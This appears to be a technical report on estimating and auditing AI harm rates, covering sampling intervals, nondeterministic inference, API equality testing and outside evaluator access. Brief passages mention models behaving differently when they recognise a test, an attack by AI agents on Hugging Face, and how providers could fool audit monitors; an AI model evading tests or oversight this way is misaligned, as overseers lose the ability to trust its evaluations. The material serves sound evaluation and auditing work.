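A Clopper-Pearson interval gives ordinary sampling a guarantee at whatever confidence the evaluator chooses. When no sampled response is harmful, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes only 4.6 times as many responses. The remaining one-in-a-million chance of error is probably small compared with the doubts about the judge and the choice of prompts, which a proof does not remove. Nazeri and colleagues object that earlier estimates of rare behaviour lack guarantees, and Wadhwa and colleagues say the same of sampling. Their objection is too strong for ordinary sampling but fair for importance sampling, where an estimate can miss most of the harm.

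BEAVER's headline result, that it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling, also depends on an unusual form of sampling. The sampling program added up only the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it had drawn, so it made slow progress when every response was different. Simply counting the share of sampled responses that were toxic would have done much better. If seven of ten responses are toxic, the 95% interval for the harm probability starts at 35%, well above the 10% that Wadhwa and colleagues used to define a risky prompt. Ten responses take at most 320 passes, while BEAVER used an average of 595 for Gemma 3 12B.

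Generalizing from single prompts to a population of prompts still requires sampling, even when the probabilities for each prompt are exact. Wadhwa and colleagues report that at least 42% of their adversarial email prompts are risky for every model, a figure they base on a Clopper-Pearson interval over 300 sampled prompts.

Proving bounds on a probability is worth the computation when a model has only a few likely answers. BEAVER computed intervals for email addresses in 16 passes. For a prompt with a harm probability near one half, sampling would take about 240,000 responses to produce an interval as narrow as the average of those.

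## Reproducing results when inference is nondeterministic

Two evaluators who use the same model, prompt and decoding settings can get different text, even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick the most probable token. Exact repetition is possible but has drawbacks. An evaluator's need for it depends on whether the claim is about a particular response or how often such responses occur.

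### Why temperature zero does not fix the text

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that has only 128 evenly spaced values from 1 up to 2, about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

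(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1 + 0.0027, which rounds to 1

In the first line, the sum of the two small numbers is large enough to round the total up. In the second, the computer adds each small number to 1 separately, and rounding removes it each time. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same total in both orders here, though not for every set of numbers.

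A model computes each token's score from sums of thousands of terms, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among many small processors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that the operations that generate text normally add these terms in a fixed order, so variation between runs does not come from which processor finishes first, as people often assume. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives the same output.

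Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. The set of requests varies, and the software divides the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *CoRun* with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains one request, two processors share the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four, each processor handles whole sums and computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The difference looks random to users because they can't see who else is using the server.

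Under greedy decoding, such a difference changes the text only when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three small models, the top two tokens were within 0.1 of each other in log-probability at about 1% of positions, meaning the top token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. In BF16, switching to another type of GPU typically shifted the gap by about 0.06.

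These figures imply roughly 0.3% of tokens would flip. The chance of at least one flip in n tokens is 1 − 0.997^n, or 59% for 300 tokens and 95% for 1,000. After a flip, the model continues from different text, so every later token can change. In the actual tests, the outputs for 31% to 100% of problems differed between at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model and benchmark.

Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by asking Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the operations involved with *batch-invariant* versions, which add numbers in the same order regardless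 of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The test used one harmless prompt and compared exact wording, so it does not show that the answers differed in any way a user would care about. The same effect probably explains why DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses in the rewording tests differed at temperature zero.

### What deterministic serving costs

The fix slowed the model down. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved version. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, have since added deterministic modes. Zhao and colleagues measured a throughput loss of up to 74% with vLLM's mode. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a 56% loss when only one of 11 requests needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower operations.

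Later systems recover much of the speed. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast operations but make every batch the same size. They process each prompt alone, then fill empty places with dummy requests. This gave 15% to 324% more throughput than vLLM's deterministic mode, but it wastes most of the computation when few people are using the server.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast operations already give the same result in any batch. Results vary because the software chooses among these operations based on the batch. They fix the few values that affect this choice and tune them in advance for the expected traffic. In November 2026 they reported that this added 4% to 17% to the time per token for two models, with 30 and 70 billion parameters. The slowdown can be much larger if the traffic changes. In one case, processing long documents took about four times as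 long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for those documents.

| Approach | Time compared with ordinary serving | Same text on another type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | 1.6 to 2.1 times | not guaranteed |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, 2026 | 1.67 to 10.3 times | not guaranteed |
| Detent, 2026 | 1.04 to 1.17 times | not guaranteed |
| All calculations in FP32 | about 2 times | usually |

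The last row comes from Yuan and colleagues, who ran the same model on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On 500 maths problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, which needs twice as much memory. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues also fixed the order of addition in most of the model's FP32 calculations. In 11 of their 12 combinations of model and benchmark, every answer was then identical on three types of GPU, and in the twelfth, the answer to one problem differed.

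### Replaying a transcript and repeating a rate

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reproducibility that an evaluator may want. *Bitwise determinism* means that the same prompt and seed produce the same text, so the evaluator can replay a transcript. *Distributional reproducibility* means that someone who draws new responses finds the same share of harmful or correct ones, within sampling error.

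A model's accuracy can be repeatable even when its individual responses are not. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 maths problems with greedy decoding under light, moderate and heavy server load. With ordinary serving, the load changed the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, a difference of about four problems, because most of the changes in final results cancelled out.

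A rate measured by sampling is less sensitive to rounding than one measured by greedy decoding. In the small tree at the start, refusal had a probability of 0.7 and compliance 0.3. Shifting the gap between their log-probabilities by 0.06, the typical difference between GPUs, raises the probability of harm only from 0.150 to 0.156. But if refusal had a probability of 0.501 and compliance 0.499, the same shift could make greedy decoding switch from always refusing to always complying.

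Top-p sampling can make the results change abruptly again. In the same tree, top-p at 0.7 keeps only the refusal. If rounding lowers the refusal's probability to 0.699, top-p also includes the compliant token, and the harm probability jumps from zero to about 0.15. An evaluator who finds a rate of zero under top-p should check whether any important token is close to the cut-off.

Yuan and colleagues argue that limited precision also makes sampled averages unreliable. They tested four models on 30 competition problems, using six combinations of batch size and number of GPUs. In BF16, the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the six combinations was 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points with 16 answers per problem, and 0.2 to 0.9 with 64. They attribute most of this variation to rounding.

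Ordinary sampling error could produce a spread of that size. If p(1 − p) averages 0.12 over the 30 problems, the standard error is 1.6 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.8 with 64. Rounding seems to act here much like a change of seed, giving new draws from almost the same distribution. If so, more samples reduce the variation from both sources.

Rounding has more chances to change an agent's results, because each early difference affects what the agent does next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts by three models at the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran each set-up ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread.

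Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average for one model, DeepSWE-preview, which solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero to get a repeatable score would have seen just as much variation between runs and would have understated the model's score at its recommended setting by 11 points.

### When the distribution itself has changed

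More samples do not help when a difference affects every response in the same way. *Quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, causes such a difference because every response comes from the model with rounded weights. A harm probability measured on the original model may still be close, but the evaluator has to measure the quantized model to find out. Some forms of quantization also make results depend more on batching. Xin and colleagues note that certain 8-bit methods set one scale for a whole batch, so other users' requests affect how coarsely the computer rounds the numbers for yours.

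A hidden change to the prompt can look like a hardware problem. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. When their tests ran past midnight, answers from different GPUs diverged by up to 37.6% in cases where they would otherwise have matched. The researchers had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware. A date may have little effect on the probability of a harmful response, but a company that adds safety instructions to its system prompt is intentionally changing the distribution.

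Providers can also replace a model without changing its name. Joshi and colleagues point out that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and offers a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes. If the model has changed, reusing a seed will not reproduce the earlier answer, and the measured harm rate may no longer apply. Outsiders can test for such a change, but a small repeat of the original evaluation could easily miss it. By the earlier calculation, telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 trials of each version.

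#### Computing resources in agent tests

An agent's output distribution also depends on the computer it works on. In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. It ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six levels of computing resources. The strictest level stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, and the most generous had no limit.

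The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strictest level. Allowing up to three times the recommended resources cut the share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of those tasks would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4 points, because the agent could now succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing such packages and run out of memory under a tight limit, while others avoid this by writing the mathematics from scratch.

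The model's weights were the same throughout, so its probabilities for any given text had not changed, but the computer's replies to its commands had changed, which altered the distribution of complete attempts. Anyone reporting the rate at which an agent succeeds or causes harm therefore has to specify the machine. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

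Benchmark designers have begun to deal with this. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) released a version with 28 revised tasks, and pass rates rose most on tasks that had failed because of outdated software, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows Anthropic's method and sets time, processor and memory limits high enough that they should not affect the score. Because of these corrections, scores from different versions can't be compared directly.

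### The argument over determinism

People mostly want deterministic inference so they can replay particular transcripts. A developer studying a rare harmful response may need thousands of attempts to see another, but one attempt is enough with the seed and a deterministic server. Programmers testing a new version of a product need to know whether an answer changed because of their edits or because of rounding. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues add that audits in finance, healthcare and law may require a company to replay a model's exact response. A saved transcript shows what the response was, but replaying it provides evidence that this model produced it.

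Joshi and colleagues accept determinism for debugging and regression tests but oppose it as the normal way to run or evaluate models. They make the familiar argument that a single greedy answer hides rare but dangerous ones. They also warn that a prompt that defeats a deterministic model once will work every time an attacker uses it.

Part of the evidence comes from four language-understanding tests with 17 models. Each model's accuracy on reworded questions was divided by its accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with sampling. But the greedy figure used one answer per question, while the sampled figure used the majority vote of ten. The comparison therefore supports taking several answers instead of one, but it does not show that anything is lost when a server can repeat those ten answers exactly.

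Suppose a model refuses a request under greedy decoding but gives 3 harmful answers in 16 samples. The greedy test has missed a serious problem, since the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer runs from about 4% to 46%. That interval is too wide to estimate the probability precisely. Random mistakes by the judge probably don't explain the result. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of three or more false alarms in 16 would be less than one in a million.

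Yet the interval is too wide to be much use for predicting how often users would see harm, and 16 samples would often miss a rarer failure. If the probability of harm were 1%, all 16 answers would be harmless 85% of the time. The example is a good argument against relying on one greedy answer, but it doesn't show that a few samples are enough to find rare failures.

A deterministic server can still sample at any temperature, with a different seed for each response, because determinism does not require greedy decoding. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 answers at temperature 1 from each of three models, then replayed them alongside different requests, and every answer matched exactly. SGLang's own deterministic mode did not reproduce every answer when another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p.

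An evaluator with such a server could run the example with seeds 1 to 16 and publish them. Anyone with the same model, software and hardware could then reproduce the three harmful answers and check the judge's labels. Running those seeds again would add no information about the harm probability, so the interval would still be 4% to 46%. Narrowing it would require new seeds, which a second evaluator could run without reproducing any of the original text.

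## Auditing a distribution from outside the developer

A second evaluator can reuse published seeds only by running the same model. Most outside auditors instead send prompts to a company's interface, where they can't see which model answers or how the company has configured it. To check a published harm rate, they first need to know whether the interface still serves the model the rate describes.

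A chatbot's system prompt can change without warning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a faulty update for the third.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | Main limit |
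|---|---|---|
| Responses only | Count harmful responses, compute intervals, compare two interfaces | Rare events take many queries |
| Log-probabilities | Also compute the probability of each response received and detect small changes to the model | Interfaces return them for only a few tokens at each step |
| Weights | Also use importance sampling, search the tree and replay responses | The company's filters, prompts and tools may be missing |
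| Employee-like access | Also examine unreleased versions, internal tests and monitoring | The company may restrict what the auditor publishes |

An auditor who receives the log-probability of every token can add up the probabilities of distinct harmful responses to get a lower bound on the probability of harm. This doesn't work if the model generates hidden reasoning before it responds.

In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested log-probabilities from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. Each endpoint is one company's interface to one model. Only 164 endpoints, or 23%, returned log-probabilities. These included endpoints for all of xAI's available models, several of OpenAI's, such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models. Azure and Fireworks returned log-probabilities for the five most probable tokens, xAI for eight, and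 the others for 20. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a list of 20 omits nearly all the unlikely tokens that might begin a rare response.

Companies can also withdraw this access. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which made the cheapest kind of monitoring more expensive. It still accepted these requests through its own interface.

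### Comparing samples from two models

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check an interface using only its responses. The auditor needs a reference, such as the published weights of an open model, and follows four steps:

1. Draw the same number of responses from the reference and the interface, using the same prompts and decoding settings.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
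3. Compute a distance between the two sets of responses.
4. Compare that distance with the distances that chance alone would produce.

The distance is a version of the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

distance = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the interface set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose each response is a single token. The reference refuses with probability 0.7 and complies with probability 0.3, while the interface refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. Two reference responses match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Two interface responses match with probability 0.82, and a reference response matches an interface response with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

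Two samples from the same model differ by chance, so the auditor can pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups and recompute the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the original distance, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ. When the distributions are the same, the auditor will wrongly conclude that they differ about 5% of the time.

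Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered. They used 25 prompts, an average of ten responses per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate. The median power to detect quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a model's text) was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The method also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

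They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024. Since a provider might reasonably use either 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both versions. They also lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, so the expected number of false alarms among the 31 endpoints was less than one. The test flagged 11. An audit of the most expensive endpoint cost between $0.14 and $0.93, depending on the prompts.

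Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's version also gave less varied responses than the original, which could make rare harmful responses even rarer. A failed test is therefore evidence that a model was changed, but not that it became more dangerous. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

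An outsider auditing a closed model has no published weights to use as a reference. They can compare the interface's current responses with earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't show that the original model was the one the company described.

### Small changes and honest differences

The 77.4% figure does not hold for every kind of change. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran the same test on smaller models that a provider had secretly quantized. Its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would achieve even if it ignored the data. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model, even when one came from a reputable provider, because companies run it with different software.

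A test can miss a dishonest provider and flag an honest one. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this as a problem with the question the auditor asks. Honest providers choose their own temperature, top-p cut-off, repetition penalties and default system prompt, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares an interface with a single reference set-up tests for all these choices at once. A fairer test would check whether the responses fit any reasonable way of serving the claimed model, but allowing more set-ups also makes a real substitution harder to detect.

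Log-probabilities make small changes easier to find. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests because of rounding, so they average ten requests from each period and test the difference between the averages by random reshuffling. They compared this with two text-based methods on 290 altered versions of five small models:

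| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing responses, as in Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| First-token log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

AUROC here measures how well a method separates altered models from the originals. The confidence intervals for the last two methods overlap, so lower cost is a clearer advantage than overall accuracy. The log-probability method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning.

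Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, which they couldn't confirm. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if its score was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, so they may have missed smaller changes. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same.

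A provider could defeat this kind of monitoring by recognising the letter "x" and sending it to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a test designed to make that harder. The auditor draws one response per prompt from the interface and about 100 from a local copy of the model, scores them all with the local copy and ranks the interface's response among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The auditor can use ordinary prompts without repeating them, so the queries are less conspicuous.

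#### Checking with a shared seed

*DiFR* (2025) contrasts these statistical comparisons with checks in which the provider and the verifier share a sampling seed. With the same seed and weights, an honest provider's tokens should match the verifier's except where rounding changes the choice between nearly tied tokens. The verifier can generate each of its tokens from the provider's preceding text, so an early mismatch does not affect later comparisons.

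If rounding changes 0.3% of an honest provider's tokens and a quantized model would change 2%, the verifier expects about three mismatches per 1,000 tokens from the honest provider and 20 from one using the quantized model. Raising an alarm at ten or more mismatches would wrongly flag the honest provider about 0.1% of the time and catch the quantized model more than 99% of the time. A few responses can therefore be enough, but the provider has to share the seed and its sampling method, and the verifier needs the weights.

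Cryptographic proofs could in principle show which model produced a response without revealing the model's weights. Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a busy service.

### What a match leaves open

An interface can pass a two-sample test and still differ from its reference in how often it gives rare responses. Suppose the reference gives a harmful one-token response with probability 0.0001 and the interface with probability 0.001. By the formula above, the distance is about 0.0000016, compared with 0.08 in the earlier example. With 250 responses from each, there is about a 76% chance that neither set would contain a harmful response, which would leave the auditor with no evidence of the tenfold difference.

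Providers who substitute another model for only some requests are also hard to catch. If a share ρ of responses comes from the substitute, the distance is multiplied by ρ². At 10%, the distance is a hundredth of what it would be under full substitution, so detection takes roughly 100 times as many responses. Yet if the original model's harm probability is 0.0001 and the substitute's is 0.01, the mixture's is about 0.0011, or about eleven times the original's.

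The similarity measure can also miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model answers "Yes, go" or "No, stop" with equal probability, and another answers "Yes, stop" or "No, go" with equal probability. Both models use each word at each position with the same frequency, so the distance is zero even though they never give the same response. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a zero distance does not prove equality, but they chose this measure because those without this flaw need far more samples.

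Even a perfect match would only mean that the interface is as safe as the reference. To measure harm, the auditor must still judge responses to harmful requests, which costs far more than testing for equality. In the most expensive of Gao and colleagues' audits, each response cost about half a cent. At that price, the 30,000 harmless responses needed to show that one prompt's harm probability is below one in 10,000 would cost about $140. Testing all 313 requests that Angell and colleagues used would cost about $44,000, not including the cost of a judge.

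### What developers disclose to auditors and the public

An outsider checking a developer's figure needs to know how the developer obtained it. Few public documents give enough detail. Across nine of them, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts. The auditor also needs to know which population the figure describes. NIST distinguishes between performance on a fixed set of questions and performance on similar questions in general, and repeating the developer's own prompts can check only performance on the fixed set.

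The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes evaluations by outsiders, and developers have begun to give some outside evaluators much deeper access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. According to Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in set categories, such as customer data or details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

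Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, as the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports. Critics still see a potential conflict of interest and want stronger government regulation.

METR's November assessments show how much can remain hidden from readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.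 METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports those conclusions.

These assessments concern the use of AI to speed up AI research, where the evidence may reveal trade secrets. A harm rate is easier to disclose because the number of responses, the number flagged and the temperature would tell a competitor little, although a developer might have good reason to withhold the harmful prompts.

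Besides METR, Anthropic is working with outside evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. In October it was also in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that auditors need to be inside a company well before a release. Apollo, which tests models for deception and is seeking this role, points to the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than the final version. A company saves many versions of a model during training, and each has its own output distribution, so samples from the released version may not describe the distribution of the version that staff used months earlier.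 In a May 2026 article, Apollo also called for access to models' internals because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its responses alone may not reveal this.

Auditors with deep access still need enough samples. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how outside evaluators can produce useful results now that companies have promised to let them in. An auditor working inside the company who samples 100 responses to a prompt and finds none harmful can rule out only harm probabilities above about 3%, the same as someone with an ordinary account. But the auditor can also use better methods, such as importance sampling, and can see which system prompt and filters were in place.

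Auditors may also want to keep their prompts secret from the developer, who could otherwise train a model to pass the audit. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for proprietary models more trustworthy.

### The contents of a checkable claim

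A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI recommends asking exactly what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) borrows a similar approach from laboratory biology, where researchers read a paper by asking what the experiment measured and which claims the measurement supports.

"The model refuses weapons requests" fails this check because it covers every wording and setting, while any test covers only some. A narrower claim would be that, for one stated request at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off, a named judge flagged 2 of 30,000 responses, giving a 95% interval of about 0.0008% to 0.024%. To check a claim of this kind, another evaluator needs to know:

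- the model version, its numerical precision, and any system prompt, filters or tools
- the decoding settings and the limit on response length
- the prompts, how the evaluator chose them and which wider population they represent, if any
- the number of responses to each prompt and the number of tries allowed per attack
- the judge, its instructions and its measured error rates
- the number of flagged responses for each prompt, with the interval, its confidence level and the method used to compute it
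- whether the responses came from the model itself or from a second model with reweighting
- where to find the transcripts and seeds, and what the developer withheld
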